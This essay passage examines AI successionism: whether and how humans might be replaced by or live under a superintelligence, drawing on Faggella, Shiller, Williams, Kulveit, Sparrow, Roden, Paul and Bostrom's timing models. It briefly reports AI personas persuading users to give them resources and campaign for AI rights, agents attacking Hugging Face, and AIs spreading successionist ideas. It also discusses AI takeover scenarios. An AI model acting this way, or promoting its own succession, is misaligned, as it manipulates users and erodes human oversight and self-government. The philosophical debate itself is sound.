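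An essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reports that Sutton also compared AIs to children, saying that no parent would want a button that could turn their child off. Parents can do without the button partly because other adults can restrain a grown child who becomes violent, but it is unclear who could restrain a superintelligence. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton said that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". But people can object to killing eight billion humans without believing that human DNA is sacred.

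The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible and, in his words, "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". He argues from thermodynamics, drawing on physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter can reorganise itself to absorb and use energy. Verdon infers that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy, and he wants e/acc to speed this up.

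Even if the physics is right, it describes what tends to happen and gives nobody a reason to help. If the goal were to turn free energy into entropy faster, burning down a library would be better than letting people read in it. Verdon presumably values the intelligence he expects the process to produce, but he needs a separate argument that intelligence is valuable, because thermodynamics doesn't provide one.

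### The worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who analyses the AI market, tries to say which successors would be good enough. In the notes to *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, he states as fact that AI will expand life beyond humanity, then asks how to make that go well. He defines a worthy successor as an intelligence so capable and wise that people would gladly prefer that it determine the future of life. About 100 guests attended a symposium he held on the idea in San Francisco, according to a report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society.

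He held another in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences. According to Vox, staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that help shape US policy. Faggella told them that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and compared it to a flame that humanity carries like a torch. He asked whether people shouldn't let AI carry it if AI could take it much further, and the audience applauded loudly.

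So a worthy successor would have to be conscious and able to spread consciousness, and the value that comes with it, further than humans can. Those are demanding conditions, and no existing system clearly meets the first. Even if a system met both, nothing in Faggella's argument explains why humanity would have to end for consciousness to spread, unless there weren't enough resources for humans and their successors.

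Some of the guests in New York hoped for longer lives and better brains. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with people and then to control its own evolution, and accepted that only a select group would make it through.

Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* proposes a stricter test, under which AIs would be more acceptable as successors if they were conscious, were clearly many distinct individuals, and cared about things like art and philosophy. A single conscious mind that spread across the galaxy might satisfy Faggella but would not meet the individuality condition. None of these conditions depends on species, so people can set high standards for a successor without favouring humans as such.

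### Painless replacement under three views

Torres sorts views on human extinction by what people think would be bad about it. Nearly everyone accepts that it would be bad at least to the extent that it caused suffering or cut lives short. Shiller's plan would avoid both if it worked, so it is a useful test of what else people think matters.

On an *equivalence view*, human extinction is exactly as bad as the process that brings it about, so if everyone freely decided not to have children, there would be nothing bad about the result. Torres holds this view, with some qualifications. On a *further-loss view*, the absence of humanity is a loss in itself, even if everybody dies peacefully in old age. Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". On a *pro-extinctionist view*, a world without humans would be better than one with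 them, though most people who think so reject killing as a way to get there.

Torres mainly considers an AI that has no moral value and leaves nothing worthwhile behind. The views differ on whether successors with good lives ought to replace humans.

| View | Successors with very good lives | Successors that feel nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad if everyone agrees | Not bad if everyone agrees |
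| Further loss, counting total well-being | Better than keeping humans | An enormous loss |
| Further loss, counting human art and friendship | Still a loss | A loss |
| Pro-extinctionist, following Benatar | Good that humans end, but no reason to create the successors | Good |

Equivalence theorists can permit replacement without seeing any reason to recommend it. Jan Narveson, for example, thinks that people have no obligation to keep humanity going, and his reasoning implies that they have no obligation to create happy machines either.

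The view in the second row is closest to Shiller's. Longtermists, who give great weight to the very distant future, have estimated that the universe could hold at least 10^58 digital people. Someone who wants as much well-being as possible would consider human extinction a catastrophe if it prevented those lives, but would readily accept it if it made room for them.

Some other losses would also disappear if the successors were good enough. Machines could finish humanity's "unfinished business", such as a complete scientific theory of the universe. If they were conscious and responsible, they could also replace the only beings known to act for moral reasons. Human singing, jokes and family celebrations are harder to replace, because the people who value them usually want them to continue, not just to be followed by something equally enjoyable.

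Benatar thinks that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to benefit from it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. So he would have no reason to replace humans with anything, though his objection to bringing people into existence might not apply to beings that never suffered.

### Whether preferring humans is a prejudice

At the 2015 party, Page accused Musk of "speciesism" for wanting to keep digital minds from taking over. The term means favouring one's own species, by analogy with racism. The argument is that if two beings are equally conscious and equally able to suffer, it shouldn't matter that only one of them is human.

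This is a good argument for treating conscious machines fairly, but it doesn't show that they should replace anyone. People who reject racism don't conclude that a nation should die out to make room for a happier one. To justify succession, Page would also need something like Shiller's claim that resources should go to whoever can get the most well-being from them.

That claim may also imply more than its supporters would accept. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three recent books on moral standing, points out that if sentience is what matters, the combined interests of insects might outweigh those of humans. A successionist who relied on total well-being would have to explain why humans should make way for machines but not for insects. They could argue that machines would have richer lives, but they would have to show that this is true.

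Bernard Williams defended the preference for humans in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He argued that the universe has no point of view, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to it, but they are important to one another. He also thought that comparing this preference to racism fails. Racists usually claim, falsely, that skin colour goes with some fault, such as stupidity. Williams thought "it's a human being" was a reason by itself, and enough of one for someone to jump into a river to save a stranger.

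Williams then imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who conclude, after careful study, that this part of the universe will not get much better until humans are gone. Someone who believed only in impartial concern for everyone might have to agree with the aliens and help them. Williams thought the only question left was which side you are on.

Peter Singer replied in *Speciesism and Moral Status* (2009) that people ask the same question in wars and ethnic conflicts, where it makes doubt look like treason. That is a serious worry about group loyalty. The alien case also tests more than loyalty, because people are entitled to defend themselves against anyone who comes to remove them, however impartial the reasons. It would test loyalty alone if the aliens politely asked humans to have no more children. Many people would still refuse, but fewer of them would see agreeing as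 a betrayal.

Successionists can also reply by accepting loyalty but widening the group it covers. If Sutton is right that people can choose to see AIs as their offspring, loyalty to one's own could extend to machines. Williams's argument implies that people may favour their own side, but it does not establish who belongs to it. The question of whether successors would continue humanity is another form of the same dispute.

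G. A. Cohen's defence of existing value, in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), doesn't depend on loyalty to any group. Suppose a museum could obtain a slightly better painting by destroying a good one it already owns. Someone who cared only about the total amount of beauty would make the trade. Cohen thought that this attitude treats valuable things as mere containers for value, and that people have reason to keep particular valuable things even when they could replace them with something a little better.

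*Alignment and succession* makes a similar point by imagining an engineered forest with walnuts, peaches and glowing mushrooms, where no insect bites people and the bears never attack. Its author would love to see such a forest, but wouldn't want forests like it to replace all the others.

Shiller's plan would end something that people do together across generations, much as a language dies when its speakers raise their children in another. Unlike the museum, which would destroy a particular painting, the plan would not destroy any particular person. An impartial alien could still regret the loss. Cohen's argument is not a prejudice in favour of humans, because it would also count against later replacing a civilisation of conscious machines with something better still.

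But Cohen thought a large enough gain could outweigh existing value, and Shiller promises an enormous one. Shiller's token communities might also preserve the species, though not its cities or most of its languages. So Cohen gives people a reason to demand a very large gain before they accept replacement, but not a reason to refuse it however large the gain.

### Why successionist ideas spread

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, criticises such ideas in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) by asking why they spread, largely setting aside whether they are true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous but keep building it, and they also want to think of themselves as good. Kulveit thinks this tension favours any story in which they are heroes, on the right side of history, and heading for a good future.

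Successionism fits that description, and most of its parts already existed. The guilt about what humans have done to other species came from environmentalism, the idea of a widening moral circle came from the civil rights movement, and the image of machines as children came from Moravec. Kulveit adds that AI systems themselves can now spread softer versions of successionism, such as talk of partnership between humans and AI. He hopes that knowing about the pressure will help people resist it a little better.

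The account is plausible, but Kulveit gives no data on who holds these views or how they came to hold them. A commenter on the post objected that it is bad form to explain opponents' views psychologically before answering them, and that one could write a very similar post about people who fear AI. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping concerns about them.

Explaining why people hold a belief does not refute it. Parents may believe that their children are clever because it pleases them, and still be right. But Kulveit's account can weaken testimony in favor of succession. If AI developers would find succession attractive whether or not it was right, then applause at a symposium is poor evidence that it is right. Shiller's argument does not rely on testimony, because readers can check its premises without trusting him.

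### Consent

Kulveit also raises direct objections, including one about legitimacy. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so he expects succession would in practice require force or trickery. This objection doesn't rest on loyalty to the species, and it would apply even if the successors were better than humans in every way. Similarly, a family that moves into someone's house without permission wrongs the owner, even if the family would enjoy the house more.

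Shiller rules out force, but it is hard to see how his plan could lead to extinction without it. Torres notes that a species will die out if its fertility stays below replacement level, even if some of its members still have children. But average fertility would not stay that low if some communities kept having large families. Suppose 99% of people accepted Shiller's argument and had no children, while the remaining 80 million doubled their numbers every 25 years, more slowly than the Amish do now. The population would be back to eight billion in less than 170 years. Voluntary extinction would require nearly every community to agree, and their descendants to keep agreeing.

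The most likely way to get such agreement without force might be a very persuasive AI. Torres imagines a superintelligence that convinces everyone on Earth that having children is wrong, so humanity dies out over 120 years. An equivalence theorist would presumably have no objection if the AI used good arguments and coerced nobody. But Kulveit warns against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy. He points out that some personas of ChatGPT-4o, a model that few people would want to run the world, have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights.

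He also accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then acting as if they had shown that the forms now likely to happen would be good. Shiller stipulates that his successors are wise, kind and conscious. Companies in a race would build whatever they could build first, and the people asked to make way for it would have to judge its merits partly by what it said about itself.

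## What human life would be like under a successor intelligence

People who lived alongside a successor intelligence might be healthier and richer than anyone alive today, yet have no say in what happened to the world. How good their lives were would depend heavily on the arrangement. Humans could die out over several generations, live as dependents of the AI, govern a protected sphere of their own, or merge with the AI. These arrangements could also coexist, with some people enhancing their brains while others lived in a territory that humans governed. Under each arrangement, it matters how well off people would be, whether they would govern themselves, whether their work would have a point, and how much of the world they would understand.

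### Dying out over generations

If humans died out without being forced to, by having fewer children each generation, the last of them could live very comfortably. They would inherit more houses than they could use, and machines could grow their food and nurse them once there were no young people to do it. They could still hold elections, but they would depend on the machines, since a town of forty pensioners couldn't run a power station alone. Their libraries would be intact, but with so few students, whole subjects would no longer be taught.

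The greatest loss might be purpose. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects most people to feel profound dismay, even though they won't be there to see it, and few to calculate whether the end of all torture outweighs the end of all love. Their dismay suggests that people care about more than their own experiences and want the things they value to last.

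Scheffler thinks many activities would also seem less worthwhile. The most vulnerable are projects that may succeed only in the distant future, and projects that are valuable because they would benefit many people for a long time. Cancer research is both kinds of project, and even an immediate cure would help patients only until the asteroid struck. He is less sure about art and scholarship, which would still have an audience for a while.

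The asteroid would kill everyone's surviving friends and children, which is dreadful enough to obscure whatever else would trouble them about humanity's end. So Scheffler adds a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everybody becomes infertile but nobody dies early. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, James's characters lose interest even in the immediate pleasures of food, sex and nature. Blumenthal-Barby's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* describes the resulting "afterlife conjecture" as the claim that people would stop valuing much of what they do if humanity did not outlive them.

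A novel is not evidence of how people would react, and Scheffler grants that guesses about such reactions are unreliable and impossible to verify. Dying people often still enjoy music and company, but this doesn't test the conjecture either, because they expect the world to outlast them.

The effect on people's lives would presumably depend on how near the end of humanity was. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher discusses the philosopher Mark Johnston's objection that Scheffler's view turns life into a Ponzi scheme, in which earlier investors are paid with later investors' money and the last get nothing. If every generation needs a later one to give its life meaning, the final generation's lives will lack meaning, and so will those of every generation before it. Danaher doubts that the problems of a distant generation could undermine lives today. People already know that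 humanity will end some day, and oncologists still treat patients. If humans took a thousand years to die out, the first few generations might hardly notice, and the last few would bear most of the loss.

Danaher's own proposal is that machines could be the later generations. He argues as follows:

1. The lives that continue after people die are an important source of meaning in their own lives.
2. People have reason to pursue projects that make such sources of meaning more secure.
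3. Artificial offspring would be more likely than biological children to provide a lasting future of the right kind.
4. So people have reason to create artificial offspring.

Danaher's artificial offspring would perceive the world and care about things much as humans do, but be less fragile. His model is Data, the android in *Star Trek*. Such beings wouldn't need air or water, and they could live long enough to travel between stars. Shiller defends replacement by appealing to the successors' well-being, whereas Danaher appeals to what they would do for people alive now. Danaher also wants humans to be able to keep having children alongside the artificial ones.

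Danaher tests whether people could care about an artificial future by repeating the asteroid case with a next generation made up entirely of androids like Data. He thinks their destruction would cause similar despair. But the violent death of millions of likeable androids might upset anyone, even if the androids were not carrying on human projects. The infertility case is a better test. Suppose humans have no more children and the androids flourish. Whether a scientist would keep working might then depend on her field. The androids might finish a mathematician's proof, but they would have no use for most medical research, such as work on a cure for cancer, because they have no cells.

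Danaher's answer to doubts about machine consciousness is less convincing. He says that people can infer consciousness in one another only from analogy and behaviour, so they should judge artificial offspring in the same way. But the analogy rests partly on other people having brains like one's own, and an engineer could build a machine to imitate the behaviour.

He adds in a footnote that the offspring must not be superintelligent. Their abilities should be within the human range or slightly beyond it, because drastically different beings might not care about human projects. His argument therefore does not support succession by the kind of machine Good and Vinge predicted.

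People could repair most of these losses as long as enough of them were young enough to have children.

### Living as dependents

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if humans were lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak was more enthusiastic in 2015, saying that people want to be the family pet and be taken care of all the time. He may be right in material terms, since a successor that liked humans could give everyone better food, housing and medical care than billionaires have now.

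Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that such people would not be free, however kind the AI was. He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory, under which being free means that nobody dominates you. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. A democratic government can tax its citizens without dominating them, because they can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it.

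Suppose a successor takes over the world's armies and power grids, promises to respect every election, and keeps that promise for five hundred years. If freedom is the absence of interference, the voters are as free as anyone has ever been. On Pettit's account, they are not free in any matter where the successor could overrule them, because it could do so at any time and they couldn't stop it.

People might change their behaviour to please a superintelligence even if it never interfered with them. Pettit's "eyeball test" asks whether citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people under a superintelligence to fail this test because they would have a strong incentive to please it. For example, a parliament might drop a bill to limit the AI's data centres before anyone had debated it.

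Sparrow doesn't think a guarantee that the AI would never want to interfere with people would be enough to make them free, because it still could if it wanted to. In Sparrow's view, they would be free only if it could not act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. The difference between never wanting to interfere and being unable to want to is very small, and it is hard to see why anyone's freedom should depend on it. Sparrow also has the more practical worry that making an AI's motives permanent would make any mistake in them permanent too.

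Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also give people a reason to hope that God doesn't exist. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could interfere in any human choice, and nobody could remove him from power. So anyone who would welcome such a God has to reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck rejects the premise that people should want to be as free as possible. He imagines humans corrupted by luxury who decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten them. An AI that could overrule them would prevent this, but one that could never act against human wishes would have to allow it. Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which allows interference when it is right. Parents already have this kind of power over children, and taking it away would do the children more harm than good.

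Unlike children, though, the dependents of a superintelligence would never grow up. The comparison with God also assumes a ruler who is good by definition, whereas an AI would be only as good as its makers managed to make it. Luck isn't particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler, but if it were, his alien example is a good reason to think some domination could be worth accepting.

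A different reply is that humans have always lived under powers they didn't control, such as droughts, plagues and empires. A drought doesn't dominate people, because it has no will they must please, but an empire does, and so did slaveholders and, for much of history, husbands. Most people who ever lived had a master of some kind, and many of them had lives worth living. Life under a successor could therefore be worthwhile too, and a kind AI would be a great improvement for someone who now lives under a brutal dictator. But people have often outlived or overthrown their human masters, and the subjects of a superintelligence might never have that chance.

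Work would be a problem even if nobody minded the AI's power. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which technology can do practically everything better than people can. Losing paid jobs is the milder problem, since people could still exercise, cook and bring up their children. The deeper problem is that even these activities would lose their practical point, because a pill could keep someone fit and a machine could be the better parent. Bostrom thinks people could still have pleasure, rich experiences and activities they enjoy for their own sake, and could adopt goals as players do in a game. Some purposes would also survive because other people care who does a thing, as when a bride wants a speech from her brother and not a better one from a machine.

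Chess is some evidence for Bostrom's view, since millions of people still play it decades after a computer beat the world champion. But today's players also have jobs, or relatives who need them, so it is poor evidence about a life made up entirely of such pursuits.

People who depended on a successor would also understand less of their world. Stewart (2024) suggests in *The human biological advantage over AI* that the gap between people and AI could become like the one between people and mice. Few people today know how a hospital scanner works, but some engineers do, and a patient could in principle learn it from them. Under a successor, perhaps no human would know. Stewart also describes a "lure" to surrender, because giving up responsibility for a troubled world would be a relief. He urges people to resist it because he believes only beings with a biological nervous system can develop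 reliable ethics. He offers little argument for this claim, but the temptation seems real whether or not he is right.

A cooperative AI could repair some of this by teaching the people who depended on it as much science as they could follow and finding work that only they could do for one another. They would govern themselves again only if the AI chose to give up its power.

### Governing a protected sphere

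A successor might instead leave humans a territory, perhaps a continent or the whole Earth, and let them govern it. People there would have real politics again, because they would set their own taxes and laws and suffer the consequences of bad choices. They would have no vote on anything outside the territory or on where its boundary ran.

By Sparrow's standard, humans would still be dominated if the successor could cancel the arrangement. History gives some reason to worry about such promises. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills for the Lakota and other Sioux. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land in 1877. A century later the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million, but the Sioux refused the money because they wanted the hills. They could at least take their claim to a court with human judges, which people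 living under a successor intelligence might not be able to do.

The people of the sphere would probably be poorer than the AI's dependents, since they would have to do their own farming and medicine. But their work would be necessary. No machine would teach the children if the teachers didn't, and patients' lives would depend on their doctors' skill.

In a sphere that excluded the successor's machines, human work would be necessary partly by choice. If a machine across the border could cure a dying child in an afternoon, the local doctor's work would matter only because her community had chosen to go without the machine. Many parents would cross the border. The sphere might lose its population if it let them go, but stopping them would mean letting children die to keep its doctors useful. The sphere could import the cures and keep other kinds of work for humans, but it would then depend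 on the successor for its medicine.

The same difficulty would arise in science, in a milder form. Researchers in the sphere could still discover things for themselves, much as people solve a crossword with the answers printed at the back of the book. They would understand their own discoveries, whereas the dependents would not understand the AI's. But knowing that the answers already existed might discourage all but the most dedicated researchers.

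Of the four arrangements, this one would let people repair the most on their own. They would keep their trades, courts and schools in use, so they could carry on if the successor withdrew or broke down.

### Merging with the AI

People might not want to live beside a superior intelligence if they could become one. Bostrom (2008) argues in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* that some posthuman ways of living would be very good, and that becoming posthuman in one of those ways could be very good for most people alive now. He means good for the person concerned, and he sets aside whether becoming posthuman is possible, what it would cost and how it would affect society.

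He relies mainly on a story told in the second person. At first you feel healthier and your memory improves. You give up four hours of television a day to play in a jazz band and write a novel. Later you celebrate your 170th birthday, speak a language that can express thoughts no human could have, and listen to music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad background music. Each step seems like one a sensible person would accept, so it is hard to say where you should have stopped.

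Bostrom also argues that people already value such capacities, at least where health is concerned. In one survey, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% said that a careful diet, exercise and not smoking would be worth it if they could live that long. The contrast supports his suspicion that people's stated wishes about lifespan are unreliable, though it also casts doubt on the 64%. Wanting to reach 100 is also very different from wanting to have thoughts that no human can have.

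*Transhumanist Values* compares people trying to picture posthuman life to chimpanzees, which lack the intelligence to understand what it is like to be human. The comparison is an equally good reason not to dismiss posthuman life for sounding strange and not to be confident that it would be better. Bostrom's story becomes vaguest at the point where his characters stop being human.

Bostrom also considers three reasons to doubt that becoming posthuman could be good for someone: the change might not preserve their identity, it might break their commitments to particular people or projects, and it might end their way of life. The second could happen if a woman enhanced her mind and her husband didn't. She might come to find his conversation about as interesting as a toddler's. Even if she still loved him, their marriage would not be the one they had promised each other.

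Danaher, like Shiller, expects it to be easier to build a new being than to improve a human. If so, a successor could arrive long before the technology that would let humans join it.

Merged people might do best on all four counts. They could be healthy for centuries, contribute to research that unaided humans couldn't follow, and deal with the AI as something like equals. They might therefore pass the eyeball test, which dependents could not. But this depends on who controls the hardware. If the AI ran the servers that held a woman's memories, it could interfere with her thoughts as well as her actions, which would make her more dependent on it than any pet has ever been on its owner. People who refused to merge would have to please the merged people as well as the AI.

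Merging with machines could be hard to undo even if the surgery were reversible. Someone who removed a memory implant in the first month would lose only a convenience. After a century of thinking with it, she would no longer understand most of her friends' jokes or be able to do her job, and she might not be able to follow her own diary. Going back to an ordinary mind would be much like developing dementia, so few people would choose it, and a doctor might refuse to help.

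### Two humanist answers

Pope Leo XIV signed an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) about AI, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), on 15 May 2026. The date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended the rights of industrial workers. The new letter concerns "safeguarding the human person", and Vox quotes a passage in which the Pope writes that "ours is the pressing duty to remain profoundly human".

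Vox treats this as an example of a common kind of humanism that lets people use technology to remedy problems such as disease but forbids them to augment the species. Under that rule, people could use an AI to cure cancer but could not merge with one. A duty to remain human also seems incompatible with agreeing to die out, however good the successors were. The rule's implications are less clear for people who remain biologically human but live as well-fed dependents. Because their bodies would be unaltered, an objection to their position would have to appeal to their dignity.

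Vox objects, much as Hayles might, that "human" has never been a fixed category. That is true, but it doesn't follow that every further change is acceptable. Cases near the boundary are a bigger problem for the rule. A vaccine looks like a remedy because it prevents disease, but it also gives healthy people an immunity they would not otherwise have had.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the appeal to fixed human traits "the naive version of humanism". In *The AI Mirror* (2024), she adopts the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea that humans have no ready-made nature and have to make themselves. AI systems learn from records of what people have already done, so she compares them to mirrors that can only show people their past. She warns that people may let these reflections determine what they become.

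Her view can permit far more physical change than the remedial rule, because it treats no particular body or brain as essential. A memory implant might be acceptable if the people who used it still decided for themselves how to live. But she would have strong grounds to object to the comfortable dependents, even if they were biologically identical to people today, because the AI would have taken over deciding what human life should be. The protected sphere would satisfy her only if its people kept changing it, because people who simply preserved life as it was in 2026 would also have stopped shaping themselves.

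## How to decide before a change that may not be undone

Anyone who compares the lives people might lead after a succession assumes that people today can judge such lives. Roden doubts that they can if the successors are strange enough, and he thinks this leaves them with a dilemma.

### The posthuman impasse

Human technology may one day produce posthumans, and the result could be wonderful or could kill everyone. The people responsible for that technology therefore seem to have a duty to work out beforehand which results would be good, which Roden calls accounting. But posthumans might have thoughts no human could follow and experiences no human could imagine, which would make accounting impossible. People could instead ignore the possibility of posthumans and consider only how a technology would affect humans and modestly enhanced humans. Roden calls this discounting and considers it irresponsible.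 This dilemma is the "posthuman impasse".

His way out runs roughly as follows:

1. Posthumans are beings that technology has enabled to live outside the human system, and this definition leaves open what they would be like.
2. Nothing of the kind has happened before, and the only sure proof that an untried technology works is a working model.
3. So the features of posthumans that matter morally are probably "diachronically emergent", meaning that nobody can infer them from the starting conditions and people have to let the process run to find out.
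4. So people can evaluate posthumans properly only once some exist.
5. People have an interest in evaluating them.
6. So people have an interest in making posthumans, or in becoming posthuman themselves.

The Game of Life, a simple computer program, illustrates the third step. Cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The rules are simple, but there is no general shortcut for telling whether a pattern will die out, so one has to run the program to find out. Roden adds that people who have seen one disconnection can predict others of the same type. That knowledge is useful if they can start again, but if the first disconnection is irreversible, it comes too late to help with the most important decision.

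The move from the fifth step to the sixth is also doubtful. People need to evaluate posthumans because they might create some, and they could avoid that need by not creating any. A couple who don't plan to have children have no duty to find out what their children would have been like. Roden could reply that a society can't decide against making posthumans, since it doesn't know which research leads to them. But without that knowledge, it couldn't set out to make them either.

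### Roden and the precautionary principle

Roden expects opponents to appeal to the precautionary principle, which places a heavier burden of proof on those who defend a possibly very harmful activity than on those who oppose it. Nobody could meet that burden for a disconnection if its effects show up only afterwards.

Roden replies that a very strict version of the principle defeats itself. If it forbids every technology whose long-run effects are uncertain, it also forbids giving up a technology, because that has uncertain effects too. Under a workable version, people would need reasonable evidence of harm before restricting anything. But evidence about disconnection will appear only when some technology is about to cause one. Nineteenth-century forecasters, for example, couldn't have guessed that the logic of Boole and Frege would lead to programming languages and transform the world.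 Roden concludes that even cautious people must put themselves in a position to recognise the danger, so trying to create posthumans is compatible with reasonable caution.

The point about strict versions is sound. The rest of the argument gives people a reason to get close enough to the change to learn about it, but not to make it. A government could let a laboratory build a machine that might manage without people, but forbid any attempt to let it do so. Whether that would work depends on the time between the first clear evidence and the disconnection itself, which might be generations for descendants with altered genes or a few hours for a program that can copy itself.

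Roden also treats the evidence as more all-or-nothing than it is. Nobody predicted Frege's logic, but Butler was warning about machines in 1863. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which is some evidence of what more capable agents might do, although these agents still needed people to run the power stations. Some versions of the precautionary principle also require less than Roden assumes. The Rio Declaration of 1992, which Sunstein quotes, states that where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective precautions.

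### Choosing to become a vampire

The philosopher L. A. Paul has studied a similar problem for individuals. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire. Your friends have already done it, and they love it but say no human can understand what it is like. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you couldn't have learned without having it, and personally transformative if it changes what you care about most; having a first child is often both.

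People usually make big decisions by imagining the outcomes and asking how much they would like each one. Paul argues that this fails for transformative choices, because people can't imagine the outcome beforehand and might judge it by different preferences afterwards. She suggests asking instead whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

Like Roden, Paul values discovery for its own sake. But someone deciding whether to become posthuman can't talk to anyone who has done it, whereas prospective parents can talk to millions of parents. Even if posthumans existed and recommended the change, their enthusiasm would be hard to interpret, as a vampire's would be, because the change itself might have caused it.

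Neither problem leaves people completely ignorant. Someone who can't imagine being a vampire may still know that it involves drinking blood. Similarly, people who don't know what it is like to be a successor can still judge whether it would let humans live, vote and keep their land. They can do part of Roden's accounting now, and that may be enough to rule out some successors.

Paul's proposal also applies to a choice someone makes about her own life. A curious person might reasonably become a vampire to find out what it is like, but her curiosity wouldn't entitle her to turn other people into vampires. Creating a successor intelligence would affect everyone, including people who aren't curious about it.

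### What waiting is worth

A more ordinary way to deal with ignorance is to wait until we know more. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until then. Sunstein gives the example of an investor who buys land containing gold that is too expensive to extract. The investor can start mining if the cost falls, and loses only the price of the land if it doesn't.

Suppose a transition to rule by AI would be worth +100 with probability 0.6 and −120 with probability 0.4, and carrying on as now would be worth 0. Suppose also that a delay shrinks all later gains and losses to 90% of their size.

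| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act now | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12 |
| Wait and learn the outcome in advance | 0.9 × 0.6 × 100 = 54 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 |
| Act now, if people could undo a bad transition at a total cost of 10 | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56 |

Waiting helps so much when it reveals the outcome because people can then call off a bad transition. If they learn nothing, they face the same gamble later with smaller stakes, and lose a little by waiting. If they could undo a bad transition with little loss, they would do best to go ahead at once, since trying it would teach them as much as waiting and bring the benefits sooner. With these figures, acting now beats even a delay that is certain to reveal the outcome whenever the total loss from a bad transition is below 15.

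The case for delay depends on the transition being irreversible and on people being able to learn more about it while they wait. If Roden is right that people can't learn what posthumans are like until posthumans exist, a delay would only postpone the risk.

But people don't have to learn much. Suppose a test catches a fraction *q* of bad transitions and never raises a false alarm. Waiting is then worth

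$$0.9\,\bigl(60-48(1-q)\bigr)=10.8+43.2\,q$$

This exceeds 12 once *q* is above about 0.03. A test that caught only one bad transition in thirty would therefore justify the delay, so the case for waiting in this example fails only if Roden is almost completely right. A test that also rejected good transitions would have to catch more of the bad ones to justify the delay.

People could also use the time to improve the odds. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, test and inspect their systems. He objects to treating it as fixed, like the odds in a throw of cosmic dice. If safety work during the delay raised the chance of a good outcome from 0.6 to 0.7, waiting would be worth 30.6 even if nobody could tell in advance how things would turn out. Developers would still have to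 learn how to build better systems, but they wouldn't have to predict what posthuman life is like.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposes that when regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should buy an option to prevent it later. He calls this the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. He also warns that any choice may cause irreversible harm, including the choice to regulate. For example, if a government delays an oil project for five years, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have, and the loss is much worse if a delay causes deaths.

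### What waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that a superintelligence with the right goals could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison between building a superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a healthy person can decline to play and go on living.

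His simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for ever, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching at once increases life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400>40$$

So people who wanted only to maximise their expected years of life should accept any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be a third.

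Launching now or never are not the only choices, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety work reduces the risk. In his basic model, people should launch as soon as the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

$$\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. At that point, the lives that another moment's safety work would save exactly balance the lives lost by waiting. For an initial risk of 20%, the formula gives these results:

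| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Launch once the risk is below | Time to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | About 8 months |
| 50% | 3.4% | About 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | About 1.3 years |

A long delay makes sense when safety work progresses at a moderate rate, especially if the initial risk is high. Waiting is pointless if the work achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough if it goes very fast.

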